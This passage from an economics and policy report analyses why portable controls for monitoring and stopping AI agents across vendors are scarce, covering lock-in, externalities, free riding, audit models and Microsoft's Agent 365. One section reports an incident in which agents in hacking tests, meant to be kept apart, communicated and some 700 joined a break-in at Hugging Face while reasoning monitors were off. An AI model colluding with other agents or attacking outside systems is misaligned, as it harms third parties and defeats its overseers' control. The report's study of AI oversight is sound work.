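Vendors can also resist. Many terms of service prohibit automated access, and Cloudflare, an internet company, has built a tool that leads suspected AI crawlers through pages of nonsense. Much may depend on how the law treats a customer's agent. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) point out in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the customer can enforce portability if the agent legally counts as the customer, but that platforms can exclude it to protect the integrity of their service if it counts as mere automation.

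### What cheap migration leaves behind

Catalini and colleagues distinguish the work of leaving a vendor from the other reasons customers stay. They argue that AI agents can match up data formats, test connections, and run the old and new systems side by side until the new one is stable, which removes any lock-in that consisted only of this labour. In their view, customers are still held by history they can't export, other parties who would have to move as well, and records in which a mistake would be too serious to risk, such as regulated audit trails. Their example is payroll, where switching providers becomes mechanically easier but the old provider still has an advantage in its unbroken record of tax filings, controls and corrected errors. The argument is theoretical, and they do not measure how much lock-in falls into each category.

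Permissions still depend on the owners of other systems, who have to accept the new agent's credentials. Audit records are easy to copy if the vendor releases them, though an auditor may want proof that nobody altered them during the transfer. Digital signatures added when the records were written would help, and Catalini and colleagues recommend this kind of cryptographic proof.

Trust in an agent takes longer to rebuild than its code. To be 95% confident that its new finance agent makes fewer than one wrong payment in 10,000, the bank would need to see about 30,000 refunds in a row without an error, which would take two months at 500 a day. Writing the agent's code faster would not shorten the wait. The bank could instead test the agent overnight on past complaints and compare its decisions with the correct ones, but only if the bank had taken its full records from the old platform. Easier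 migration therefore makes portable audit records more valuable.

Past cases also make future checking cheaper. In a simplified form, Catalini and colleagues' formula for the cost of having a person check a task is

c = w × t / (S × χ)

where w is the checker's wage, t is the time it takes to find out whether the result was right, S is the checker's expertise, and χ rises with the platform's stock of resolved cases. If this history raises χ from 1 to 3, a check that would have cost $60 costs $20. A bank that makes 10,000 checks a year would then pay an extra $400,000 a year on a platform without such a history.

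If the bank had the right to export its own cases, it could take them with it, but not what the vendor had learned from other customers' incidents. An independent supplier could learn from incidents across many platforms and keep that knowledge available to a customer that switched. This would give the supplier an advantage over any one platform's console.

Catalini and colleagues also argue for independent suppliers on the grounds that a checker that shares an agent's model or data will share its failures. But they think platforms may come to sell the agent, the checking and insurance against mistakes as one product, because the company that runs an agent can see risks as they form. Alternatively, they foresee insurers partnering with specialist checkers. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs moved toward this arrangement in February 2026, when it launched an insured agent that an outside firm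 had certified.

### Whether a vendor's console is another form of lock-in

An obvious objection is that a control plane sold by one platform vendor makes it easier to leave other platforms but harder to leave that vendor. In the earlier example, leaving a platform cost $500,000, including $150,000 to rebuild controls. Suppose the bank now governs all three of its platforms from vendor A's console. Leaving platform B or C would cost only $350,000, because the policies and records stay in the console. But leaving A entirely could cost up to $800,000, made up of $350,000 to move A's own agents and as much as $450,000 to rebuild controls for all three platforms.

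A console's connections to its vendor's other products could raise that figure. Microsoft built Agent 365 around its own identity and security services, and the product also gives agents access to Work IQ, which draws on a company's data and working relationships. *Microsoft Wants to Run the Agentic Enterprise* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) argues that companies must decide who controls the working knowledge that Microsoft's agents use and improve. A console is harder to replace if the agents it governs depend on that knowledge.

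Defenders of the competition view can reply that vendors will offer good terms to win this role, and that customers can bargain before they commit. A bank could insist on the right to export its policies and records in a usable form, and to keep the console even if it moved all its agents off A's platform. Catalini and colleagues similarly advise most companies to rent AI models but own the systems they use to check them.

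This reply is reasonable for large customers that know what to ask for. Without such terms, a vendor's console meets only half the definition of a portable control, because it works on rival platforms but doesn't survive a change of vendor. Vendors competing to govern everyone's agents could therefore extend their consoles to many rival platforms while offering very little portability.

### What competition should produce

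If competition corrects the undersupply of cross-system controls, smaller vendors should offer controls that work on the most rival systems, because they have the most customers to win. They should also readily let outside controls work on their own systems, in the hope that rivals will do the same. But the lock-in explanation also predicts that smaller vendors will be more open, so finding this pattern wouldn't show which explanation is right.

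The leaders' behaviour over time is more informative. If competition works, then as more of their customers run agents on several platforms, leaders should first let outside tools see their agents and later let those tools stop them. If leaders refuse and still keep those customers, competition is not putting enough pressure on them.

Independent suppliers should also thrive, winning customers from the platforms' own consoles and gaining access to stop commands as well as logs. Their tools should keep working across platforms even after a platform owner buys the company, as Google did with the cloud security firm Wiz. An independent market that consisted mostly of tools that only read logs, or whose products stopped covering rival platforms after each acquisition, would fall well short of what this view predicts.

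## The case that the shortfall comes from outside harms and weak demand

Independent suppliers might offer too few portable controls even if every platform gave them full access and customers could switch vendors at no cost. A supplier with no lock-in to protect will still build a control only if customers will pay more than it costs. The stop command in the earlier example would cost £6 million a year but save customers only £5 million, so nobody could sell it at a profit. It would also save account holders and shops £3 million, which makes it worth building, but each of them has too little at stake to get the others to pay.

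### Who suffers, and who could have prevented it

Security researchers noticed this problem long before companies used AI agents. Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical weaknesses do. For example, when an American customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying, so banks had a reason to protect their systems. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless, and widespread fraud followed. American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security.

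The bank's double refund could work the same way. Suppose the bank takes the second refund out of the shop's account. The shop can't see any of the three vendors' consoles, so it would struggle to show that both refunds were for the same complaint. The bank could show this by combining the logs, but it has little reason to buy a tool for that while the shop bears the loss. If the bank had to justify every refund it charged to a shop, it would want the tool, even though the cost of leaving a vendor would be the same.

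Anderson also cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that a computer owner might happily pay $100 for software that protects the machine, but hardly $1 to stop attackers from using it against Amazon or Microsoft. *Information Security Economics* describes a similar argument from 2000, when Camp and Wolfram compared insecure computers to air pollution and proposed trading vulnerability credits like carbon credits. By this reasoning, companies will pay much more for controls that limit what their agents spend than for controls that stop those agents from harming strangers.

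Some of the outside harm comes back to the customer. A bank whose agents keep taking money from shops will lose business and attract its regulator's attention. If only £1 million of the outsiders' £3 million returned to customers, they would pay £6 million for the stop command, just enough to cover its cost. The argument therefore depends on how much of the harm stays outside, which nobody seems to have measured for agents.

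### Free riding along a chain of agents

Safety in the bank's chain depends on several parties, each of which would like the others to do the work. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, models this by giving each party the payoff

P(F) × v − c × x

where x is the party's effort, c is the cost of each unit of effort, v is what the party gains if the system works, and P is the chance that it works. F combines everyone's efforts. It can be their sum, the lowest of them (the weakest link) or the highest (the best shot).

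The effectiveness of monitoring for suspicious refunds depends roughly on the total effort put in by all parties. Suppose that without monitoring, accidents would cause £9 million of damage a year: £4 million to the bank, £0.5 million to vendor B and £4.5 million to outsiders. Each extra unit of monitoring prevents less damage than the one before.

| Unit of monitoring | Damage prevented | Saving to the bank | Saving to vendor B | Saving to outsiders |
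|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | £1.6m | £0.2m | £1.8m |
| 2 | 20% | £0.8m | £0.1m | £0.9m |
| 3 | 10% | £0.4m | £0.05m | £0.45m |
| 4 | 5% | £0.2m | £0.025m | £0.225m |

A unit costs the bank £1 million but B only £0.5 million, because B can see inside its own platform. If each acts alone, the bank buys one unit and B buys none. Varian found that, in general, the party with the most to gain relative to its cost does all the work, the others free ride, and the total is too low. The work may also fall to a party with higher costs, as it does here, where B could do it for half the price.

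A market can correct part of this shortfall. If B sells monitoring at cost, the bank will buy two units. A third would cost £0.5 million and save £0.9 million in total, but the bank and B together would gain only £0.45 million of that, so they stop at two. Competition between vendors can bring the price down to cost, but the bank and B would still have no financial reason to consider what outsiders would save.

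Tracing a complaint across platforms is closer to a weakest-link problem. If platform C drops the reference number that ties the two payment jobs to the complaint, A and B have wasted their effort in passing it along. Varian found that reliability in such problems depends on the party with the least to gain relative to its cost. When costs vary, adding parties makes the system less reliable, which is a problem for companies that keep adding platforms.

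Free riding is not inevitable, though. If all the parties in a weakest-link system have the same costs and benefits, Varian found no shortfall, because a party that cuts its effort lowers everyone's safety, including its own. The parties could still get stuck at a low level of effort, each refusing to do more than the others, and a common standard might be enough to raise it. Varian counted only harm to the parties themselves, so his result is less reassuring for the shop.

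The best-shot case applies when one good check is enough. Any of the three platforms could catch the duplicate payment, so each vendor may leave the job to another. Varian's results for this case match those for total effort. An independent supplier can avoid some of the free riding by charging everyone who uses its check, but charging is harder if it supplies an open standard or free software that anyone can copy.

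These cases also call for different kinds of liability. When safety depends on total effort, Varian's solution is to charge the party that can prevent failures most cheaply for everyone else's losses. In the example, that party is vendor B. This doesn't generally work when safety depends on the weakest link. A court would instead have to set a standard of care and charge only those who fell below it.

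### When one firm's neglect discourages another

In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) asked whether firms have enough reason to protect themselves against a risk that also depends on other firms. Their main example is airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but a bomb can still arrive in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't screen.

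Their numbers can describe vendors B and C deciding whether to check the instructions that enter their platforms. An accident costs a vendor 1,000. Without checks, a vendor has a 20% chance of an accident that starts on its own platform. If the other vendor has no checks, there is also a 10% chance that a bad instruction will arrive from that vendor's platform. Checks cost 185 and stop only accidents that start on the vendor's own platform.

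If C has checks, B saves 200 by installing its own, so it does. If C has none, B would save only 180, because some of the accidents it prevents would have been followed by one from C anyway, and a second accident adds no damage. B therefore doesn't install them. C reasons in the same way, so either both install checks or neither does. Each loses 185 if both do and 280 if neither does, but neither will install checks unless it expects the other to.

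The problem grows in a network where one unprotected member can infect all the others. With the same numbers, protection is worth 180 to a firm with one unprotected neighbour and about 77 to a firm with nine. Kunreuther and Heal show that this value falls towards zero as the number of unprotected neighbours rises.

This argument depends on protection being useless against harm that comes from elsewhere. Kunreuther and Heal note that El Al was an exception among airlines because it also screened transferred bags. They also discuss vaccination, where the incentive is reversed because a vaccine protects people from one another and is therefore worth more when few others have had it. A portable control that applied the bank's rules to every incoming request, whichever platform it came from, would resemble El Al's screening. Neglect by other vendors might then increase demand for it. The model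 is more worrying for controls that check only what enters directly through one platform.

If vendors had to pay for accidents they passed on, B would install checks whenever they cost less than 300, whatever C did. But someone would have to prove where each accident began. After a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988, experts needed many months to work out which bag had carried it and where the bag had come from. Tracing the double refund would mean reconciling three vendors' logs. Liability would give companies a reason to want linked telemetry, but courts might need that telemetry before they could impose liability.

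### Buyers who can't tell good controls from bad

Even a company that would bear all the harm might not pay for a good control if it couldn't recognise one. Anderson applies Akerlof's analysis of used cars to security products. Suppose there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who think they have an even chance of getting a good car will offer $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell for that, so only bad cars remain and the price drops to $1,000.

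A supplier whose stop command works 99% of the time faces the same difficulty if a competitor sells an unreliable one with an identical description. The comparison with used cars is imperfect because the bank can test a stop command on harmless agents before it buys, and can repeat the test every month. The bank would find it much harder to test whether a product's logs will be complete enough to explain an accident that nobody has imagined.

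Anderson observes that purchasing managers often buy from well-known suppliers even when they know the product is inferior, because this lowers their risk of being fired when something goes wrong. With agents, the same habit would lead them to choose a large platform's console over a better one from a small independent supplier, even if there were no switching cost.

Outside evaluation could help buyers, depending on who pays for it. Under the Orange Book, an early security standard, the US government carried out its own evaluations and relied on the results. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor paid a commercial evaluator, so it had a reason to look for the one that would ask the fewest questions. Anderson was involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations under this system and found none of them satisfactory.

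### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's tests of its models' hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

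Hugging Face had no part in the tests, but it had to clean up afterwards. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company rebuilt compromised machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists while its staff worked around the clock. Its chief executive then had to ask OpenAI for remedies, including $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The incident also disrupted OpenAI, which delayed its largest training runs and moved staff to security work, according to its own *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

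Neither company could see the whole incident as it happened. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, but when it announced this on July 16, it didn't know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It connected its agents to the intrusion only on July 20. OpenAI has since concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

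Outsiders learned more later because OpenAI let investigators from METR and Redwood Research work at its offices for six days. OpenAI supplied the data and could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report discloses. METR stands by its findings, but it acknowledges that some decisions about drafting and redaction were affected by concern that the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. An auditor with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back. California has since sued OpenAI, alleging that it withheld details of such incidents from the state's attorney general (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

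Lock-in can't explain why the monitors were off, since OpenAI was running the tests for itself and had no customer to keep. But OpenAI may have neglected them because it misjudged the danger, rather than because others would bear the harm. The incident also happened inside a laboratory, so a portable control sold to companies would not have covered it. Still, it shows that an agent can do harm far from the only firm in a position to monitor it.

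### A model with a vendor, a customer and an auditor

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, bring switching costs and weak oversight into one model. It has a vendor and a deployer, which is the company that uses the vendor's AI system. A regulator stands in the background, with penalties that are fixed in advance. The order of events is:

1. The vendor chooses t, how easy its system is to audit, and e, how much it does to prevent harm.
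2. The deployer sees both choices, decides whether to adopt the system, and chooses how much to monitor it, m.
3. Harm either occurs or doesn't. If evidence comes to light, the regulator can penalise the vendor.

The probability of harm, q, is θ − e, where θ is the risk if the vendor does nothing. The probability of evidence, p, rises with both t and m. If the deployer adopts the system, the vendor's payoff is

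B − (cost of t) − (cost of e) − F × q × (p + Δ)

where B is its gain from the sale, F is the scale of penalties, and Δ is the extra exposure that comes from independent audits. The deployer's payoff is

V − I − (cost of m) − κ × q × (1 − p × δ/(1+s))

where V is the value of the system, I is the cost of installing it, and κ is the deployer's loss if harm occurs. The last part of the formula is its recourse, the share of the loss that it can recover when it has evidence. With free switching, s is 0 and the share is δ. When s is 1 the share halves, and when s is 9 it falls to a tenth, because a customer that can't credibly threaten to leave gets little from a complaint.

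The vendor makes its system just auditable enough to satisfy purchasing rules, because anything more would cost money and make penalties more likely. Its effort to prevent harm then depends on how likely it is to get caught, which depends partly on how much the deployer monitors. As lock-in rises, the deployer gains less from evidence and monitors less, so the vendor faces fewer penalties and does less to prevent harm. Burnat and Davidson call this "proxy compliance", meaning the vendor meets the visible requirement but prevents less harm than would be best for society.

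In their worked example, θ is 0.6 and preventing all of the harm is best for society. The table adds two cases calculated from the same equations: free switching without audits, and strong audits with high lock-in.

| Setting | s | Δ | Monitoring | Prevention | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Portability alone | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
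| Free switching | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| High lock-in, strong audit | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Portability, strong audit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Portability alone reduces expected harm by 26.8%. Making switching completely free reduces it further, but more than half of the original harm remains. Strong audits reduce expected harm to zero, with or without portability.

Audits work at any level of lock-in because Δ does not depend on the deployer. Even if a locked-in deployer stops monitoring, an independent auditor can still find evidence against the vendor. In the example, the minimum auditability that purchasing rules require gives the vendor enough reason to prevent 0.18 of the harm even if nobody monitors. An audit strength of 0.42 supplies the rest, whatever s is. Burnat and Davidson prove that some finite audit strength is always enough if penalties are above zero. They warn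 that a captured or ceremonial audit adds little to Δ, and Anderson makes the same complaint about evaluators whom vendors choose and pay.

Burnat and Davidson's numbers are illustrative, not estimates from a real market. Their model has one vendor and runs only once, so it leaves out reputation and competition. It treats the switching cost as given and assumes the deployer can see how much the vendor does to prevent harm, which removes the problem of judging quality.

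The example also sets κ at 1, so the deployer bears a loss as large as the whole harm. If half of the harm fell on outsiders instead, the deployer would monitor less, and expected harm with portability alone would rise from 0.27 to 0.32. But a portable control might lower the cost of monitoring as well as make it easier to leave. Halving that cost, with s at 1, brings expected harm down to 0.21, the same as with free switching. The model may therefore understate how much portable controls could reduce harm, though strong audits would still reduce it much more.

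### How to tell this explanation from lock-in

If outside harms and weak demand explain the shortfall, independent suppliers should undersupply the same controls that platform vendors do. Both should offer plenty of spending limits and protection for the customer's own data, but far fewer controls that protect people outside the company. If lock-in is the main cause, independent suppliers with good access should provide the missing controls, because they have no captive customers to lose.

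Changing who pays for accidents should also increase supply, even if switching vendors remains just as expensive, and should do so much more than only making switching easier. If customers had to pay for all the harm their agents did to outsiders, the stop command would be worth £8 million to them instead of £5 million, and someone could profitably build it for £6 million. Free switching would leave its value at £5 million. In Burnat and Davidson's model, liability for actual harm leads the vendor to do more to prevent it, without relying on the deployer to monitor.

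Weak demand gives a vendor a reason not to build a control, but no reason to block one that a customer and an independent supplier are willing to pay for. If a vendor refuses to give such a tool access to its platform when doing so would cost little and create no serious security risk, lock-in is the better explanation.

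## What agent platforms offer for rivals' agents in 2026

Microsoft runs its own agent platforms, including Copilot Studio and Foundry, and also sells Agent 365, a console that covers agents on rivals' platforms. Agent 365 is therefore a good test of the three explanations. Comparing its controls over Microsoft's own agents with its controls over agents at Amazon or Google shows how much Microsoft can still do when it doesn't run the platform the agents are on.

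### How far Agent 365 extends

Microsoft announced Agent 365 in November 2025, promising a single registry, access controls and security for agents. The product went on general sale on May 1, 2026. According to Microsoft's *Choose an ecosystem partner for agent security and governance*, it costs $15 per user per month alone and is included in the Microsoft 365 E7 subscription. Each licence covers a person who manages agents, sponsors them or uses them for work. A bank with 5,000 such employees would pay $900,000 a year for standalone licences, regardless of how many agents it ran.

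Charging per person gives Microsoft a reason to cover as many rivals as it can. It earns nothing extra when the bank connects another agent from Amazon, but each connection makes the licences more useful. It can also charge for employees whose agents all run on other platforms.

Microsoft's coverage of outside agents has grown quickly. In May, Microsoft could import agents into its registry from two outside platforms, Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI, which Google now calls the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. By June, it had added Salesforce Agentforce and Databricks Genie. In November, Microsoft announced that agents on more outside platforms would receive an identity in Entra, the service that many companies use to manage employees' logins. Some outside agents, including those on Amazon Bedrock, already had one. The rollout covers eleven platforms, from Amazon, Google, Salesforce,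 Databricks, Snowflake, Anthropic, OpenAI, Oracle, SAP, ServiceNow and UiPath, and Microsoft expects to complete it in December.

Customers can't yet rely on all of this. In June the import feature, registry sync, was still in preview, and Microsoft advises customers not to use preview features in production. An administrator also had to press a button to update the list, so a new agent on Amazon's platform might be missing from the console until the next update. Microsoft had planned to take registry sync out of preview in July. The Entra identities for outside agents were in preview in November, and their capabilities varied by platform.

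Once a company connects a platform, the console shows what each agent is, who owns it and which tools it uses. On some platforms, the console also shows what users asked the agent, what the agent did, which other agents it called and whether it succeeded. In the double refund case, the console could show all three vendors' records on one screen, though staff would still need a common reference number to link them easily.

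Some evidence will stay divided between vendors even with a good console. Hinchcliffe describes a Microsoft demonstration in which its AI assistant, Copilot, updates a sales record in Salesforce while an employee looks at related emails and chats. Salesforce decides which changes the employee may make, and Microsoft governs the emails and chats. If the record ends up wrong, the employee's company will need evidence from both vendors.

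Smaller suppliers have also connected their agents to the console. In June, Microsoft listed 23 partners, including Box, Canva and Zendesk, whose agents register with Agent 365 and report their activity to it, although Microsoft marked five as "coming soon". Many of these agents work inside Teams, Outlook or Copilot, so partners that open their agents to the console gain access to Microsoft's customers. Both the competition view and the lock-in view predict this openness from small firms, so the partner list isn't evidence for one over the other.

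### What the console can do to an agent at Amazon

In June, an administrator connecting Amazon Bedrock to Microsoft's Agent 365 had to create an access key in the company's Amazon account and enter it in Agent 365. Microsoft listed ten permissions the key needed: six to list agents and read their details, three to run a model or an agent, and one to delete an agent. It listed three for Google, to list, read and delete agents, though a company could grant full administrator rights instead.

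Neither list includes a permission to pause an agent. In May, Microsoft said that commands to start, stop and delete outside agents would come "soon". *What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026), Microsoft's account of the launch features, says these actions start with deletion, and only where the outside platform supports it.

Deleting an agent is a poor way to stop it in an emergency. Suppose the bank's finance agent runs on Amazon's platform, and staff notice that its first payment call for a refund has timed out. The agent might try again and pay the refund twice. To prevent that from this console, staff would have to delete the agent, then rebuild it before it could handle anyone else's refund. They would be reluctant to do that on a suspicion, whereas a pause would only delay a few refunds while they checked the ledger.

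Staff can also use the finance agent's Entra identity to revoke its access or apply whichever Entra access policies the platform supports. But this only affects systems that check that identity. Revoking it blocks the next refund if the bank's ledger checks it, but the refund would presumably still go through if the ledger relies on a credential from Amazon instead.

The access key is a security risk, because anyone who stole it could read, run or delete the bank's agents at Amazon. Vendors therefore have a legitimate reason to be careful about what outside tools can do. In November, Microsoft introduced a way to connect supported platforms without storing a long-lived key, which reduces this risk but doesn't settle what the outside tool should be allowed to do.

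Microsoft doesn't always need an agreement with a rival to get access, because customers can sometimes grant it themselves. The bank grants the key's access from its own account, using permissions that Amazon already makes available. It can't grant access that Amazon doesn't offer, though.

The table compares the two kinds of agent. "Documented" means that Microsoft describes the feature without a preview label.

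| Function | Microsoft's own agents | Agents at Amazon or Google |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Documented: owner, permissions, tools and usage | Preview: details vary by platform |
| Identity | Documented: Entra identity, with a person responsible for it | Preview: Entra identity, with rollout due to finish in December |
| Telemetry | Documented: activity data that customers can export | Preview: activity on supported platforms |
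| Policy enforcement | Documented: rules on data and tools, and on access when an agent acts for a user. Preview: blocking a single harmful action | Preview: supported access policies |
| Stopping | Documented: block or delete, depending on which tool the company used to build the agent | Preview: delete, with start and stop promised in May |

The table's entries on stopping agents date from May and June, and Microsoft may have added commands since. The table covers only Microsoft, so it doesn't show whether Amazon, Google, ServiceNow, Salesforce, OpenAI and Anthropic offer more or less for rivals' agents.

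### Gaps in Microsoft's control of its own agents

Microsoft's control over its own agents is less complete than the table suggests. Administrators can block an agent across a whole organisation, but the effect depends on where it was built. Blocking an agent built in Copilot Studio affects its availability in Copilot and in other products such as Teams and Outlook, while blocking one built in Foundry or SharePoint affects only Copilot Chat. Administrators can use the console to delete an agent that an employee made with Agent Builder, a simple tool inside Copilot. They can reassign a shared agent only if it was built in Agent Builder or Copilot Studio.

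Blocking an agent may not stop work it has already started. Microsoft defines blocking as preventing anyone in the organisation from using the agent. That would stop an employee from giving the agent a new task, but it would not necessarily halt a payment job already under way.

Microsoft has no competitive reason to limit its console's control over its own Foundry agents. Those limits more likely have technical causes, such as differences between the products' interfaces, or result from a decision to build other features first. The same causes could also explain much of the console's limited control over Amazon's agents, so it is weak evidence that either company is trying to keep customers locked in.

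The comparison is imperfect because a company can presumably also manage a Foundry agent from Foundry itself, so Microsoft might see little need to repeat those commands in Agent 365. A bank with agents at Amazon can likewise use Amazon's console, but then its staff must learn several consoles and watch them all in an emergency, which is the problem Agent 365 is supposed to solve.

### Control without the platform's help

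Microsoft can have more control over a rival's agent on an employee's laptop than over one in Amazon's cloud. In May it announced that Defender and Intune, its security and device-management software, would detect AI agents on Windows computers. It began with OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own machine, and planned to add others, including Anthropic's Claude Code. It also planned to preview a Defender feature in June that could block a coding agent while it was running. Microsoft can do this without a stop command from Anthropic because it controls the operating system.

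Microsoft's network controls follow the same pattern. They can restrict which websites an agent connects to and which files it transfers. At launch they covered Copilot Studio agents and agents on employees' devices, where Microsoft can route the traffic through its own checks.

An independent supplier can do something similar by controlling the connection between agents and a company's systems. MoonPay, a payments company with more than 30 million customers, has adopted this approach. Its employees had connected AI assistants to email, calendars and other internal systems through MCP servers, the programs that give agents access to tools and data. The security team had no reliable list of these servers and no record of what agents did through them. The team wanted one product that covered Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and the coding tool Cursor, and could block unapproved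 servers.

MoonPay chose a Speakeasy product after a 30-day trial with its own agents. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *AI Governance in Regulated Industry*, the product has since brought more than 200 MCP servers under control and covered more than 60,000 agent sessions across more than 5,000 connections. This account is likely to be favourable, because Speakeasy and MoonPay wrote it and Speakeasy is a member of the foundation that published it. The figures measure the product's coverage, not how many harmful actions it has prevented.

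The product is a gateway between agents and MoonPay's internal systems. When an agent requests access to a system, the gateway checks MoonPay's existing login service and allows or refuses the request. MoonPay can set permissions for each server, tool and team, and the gateway records the user, the request and the result. It can also look for card details, passwords or destructive commands, and log or block them. In the earlier example, the bank's alternative was to revoke platform C's credential, which would have stopped every refund. A gateway like this could close the refund tool to one team and leave it open to others.

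This control is largely portable. If MoonPay replaced Codex with Claude, its rules and records would stay in the gateway. They would be harder to keep if it replaced Speakeasy, which supplies the controls, so MoonPay now depends less on agent vendors but more on Speakeasy. But Speakeasy has less reason than a platform owner to favour one company's agents over another's.

The gateway can control only the requests sent through it. Refusing a request doesn't stop the agent that made it, and the agent may try something else. An agent that works entirely inside Salesforce, using Salesforce's own tools, might never send the gateway a request. The MoonPay case covers assistants and coding tools that employees use, and it attributes their common controls to the fact that they all connect through MCP. MoonPay had also put visibility first, and in September it still planned to add policies for detecting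 and responding to problems.

Other independent suppliers act through the platform's own commands. Rencore's *Automation actions for Microsoft Agent 365* lists several that its governance software can run on Microsoft's platform. One creates an Intune policy that stops an unapproved agent from running on company computers. Another deletes an agent "blueprint", the template behind a group of agent identities, along with the identities based on it. Rencore warns customers to disable the blueprint first if anyone might still be using it. Such a supplier can have real authority, but only through commands that the platform owner has built and continues to offer.

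In both arrangements the company that runs the agents buys the controls, and that helps explain which controls exist. MoonPay required its supplier to accurately detect personal information, card details and health records, all data that a regulated payments company could get into trouble for leaking. Pozin and Baroudi's list of launch features similarly emphasizes tools against data leaks, risky access and oversharing. One of Microsoft's tools also checks how agents treat the people they talk to, but most of the features protect the company that pays for them, as the third explanation predicts. Lock-in can't explain that emphasis, since these tools cover Microsoft's own agents too.

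### Other vendors that want to run the console

Amazon is building its own controls around Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. AiSeek's *AWS Agent Registry launches in GovCloud US‑West* (2026) describes a central catalogue of agents and tools with approval steps and audit logs. The catalogue became available to American public-sector customers in one of Amazon's government cloud regions on November 6. These features help with inventory and record-keeping but don't include a command to stop an agent. However, Majid found that AgentCore's gateway can block some tool calls.

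Amazon wants to govern agents as well as catalogue them. Kelly (2026) reports in *Trust and security top of mind* that governance, observability and security are central to the agent strategy that AWS chief executive Matt Garman set out on December 1. Hinchcliffe counts two products from that announcement, Greenlight and Context, as part of AWS's attempt to govern agents' work. That governance could be limited to agents on Amazon's own cloud, so the announcements are better evidence that AWS is competing to govern agents than that it has authority over rivals' agents.

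Vendors don't seem to be choosing a single console to govern their agents. OpenAI and AWS have joined the alliance around ServiceNow's AI Control Tower, but Microsoft is giving identities to agents from both. It is doing the same for agents from Salesforce, Google, Anthropic and ServiceNow itself, even though ServiceNow is competing to provide the console that companies use to govern every vendor's agents.

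The number of leading vendors on Microsoft's list gives the competition view some support, since so many would be unlikely to appear there if they were determined to keep rivals' consoles out. But a vendor can allow an identity and a registry entry with little risk to its lock-in. Salesforce and SAP also set rules on how outside software may use their systems, so being on the list doesn't show which commands a vendor allows.

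### Why authority lags behind reach

Frontier's review of 23 products provides an outside check on whether this gap extends beyond Microsoft. It used public evidence available on November 9 and separated documented ways of controlling agents from claims, launches and previews. Frontier warns buyers that a common screen doesn't prove that a product has common policies or a working way to enforce them, which agrees with the pattern at Microsoft. But it treats a lack of public evidence as an uncertainty to resolve, so the review can't establish that any particular product lacks a stop command.

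The review also describes the opposite weakness, in which a product may reliably block a tool call but have little information about the business rule behind it. A gateway like MoonPay's could stop a card number from leaving the company, yet let both of the bank's refunds through because each looked legitimate. The ability to block single actions therefore doesn't replace records that cover the whole chain.

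Microsoft's strategy probably doesn't explain why Agent 365 has so little control over rivals' agents, since the product would be more valuable if it could pause an agent on Amazon's platform. If a lock-in motive limits that control, it is more likely to be Amazon's or Google's, because they decide which commands their platforms offer. Microsoft's documents can't confirm that motive, and show only that Microsoft limits its promises to what each outside platform supports.

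Microsoft has a reason to make its console hard to leave. At its Ignite conference in November, chief executive Satya Nadella urged companies to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". Hinchcliffe points out that Microsoft wants to supply much of the technology for both. Microsoft can let customers choose among many AI models while the layers that hold their working knowledge and test and run their agents, which Microsoft supplies, become more valuable to keep.

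Hinchcliffe argues that portability means being able to take policy decisions, evaluations and records of past actions to another system and keep operating, whereas a connector only lets another agent reach a service. Agent 365 partly meets this standard for portability, because customers can export activity data and a list of their agents. Under the lock-in view, a vendor would allow these exports fairly readily. Policies would be harder to move, because Agent 365's policy templates combine settings from Entra, Defender, SharePoint and the data-protection service Purview. A company that left would probably have to rewrite them for services that work differently.

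Missing interfaces and a young market better explain why Agent 365 can detect more agents than it can stop. The product had been on general sale for about six months when Microsoft announced the November features, and its control of Microsoft's own agents was also uneven. Listing agents is also simpler than stopping them safely.

Immaturity will become a weaker excuse over time. Microsoft was importing agents from two outside platforms in May and rolling out identities for agents on eleven in November, so it can extend its reach quickly when it has something to connect to. If its console covers many more platforms by the end of 2027 but still can't pause an agent on the largest ones, the owners of those platforms will be the most likely obstacle.

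## Whether platforms let outside tools watch and stop agents

In April 2026 SAP, whose software runs accounting, purchasing and payroll for many large companies, restricted what other firms' AI agents may do on its systems. The dispute that followed was mostly about agents that carry out tasks, such as a Microsoft agent that looks up an invoice in SAP and pays it. A monitoring tool needs less access, because it only has to read records of what agents did and halt one in an emergency. But a rule written to restrict agents can also apply to the tools that monitor them.

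### What SAP prohibited

An API (application programming interface) is a set of commands that lets one program use another. The policy that SAP (2026) published on April 27 allows customers and other firms to use only SAP's published APIs, and only for the purposes SAP has documented.

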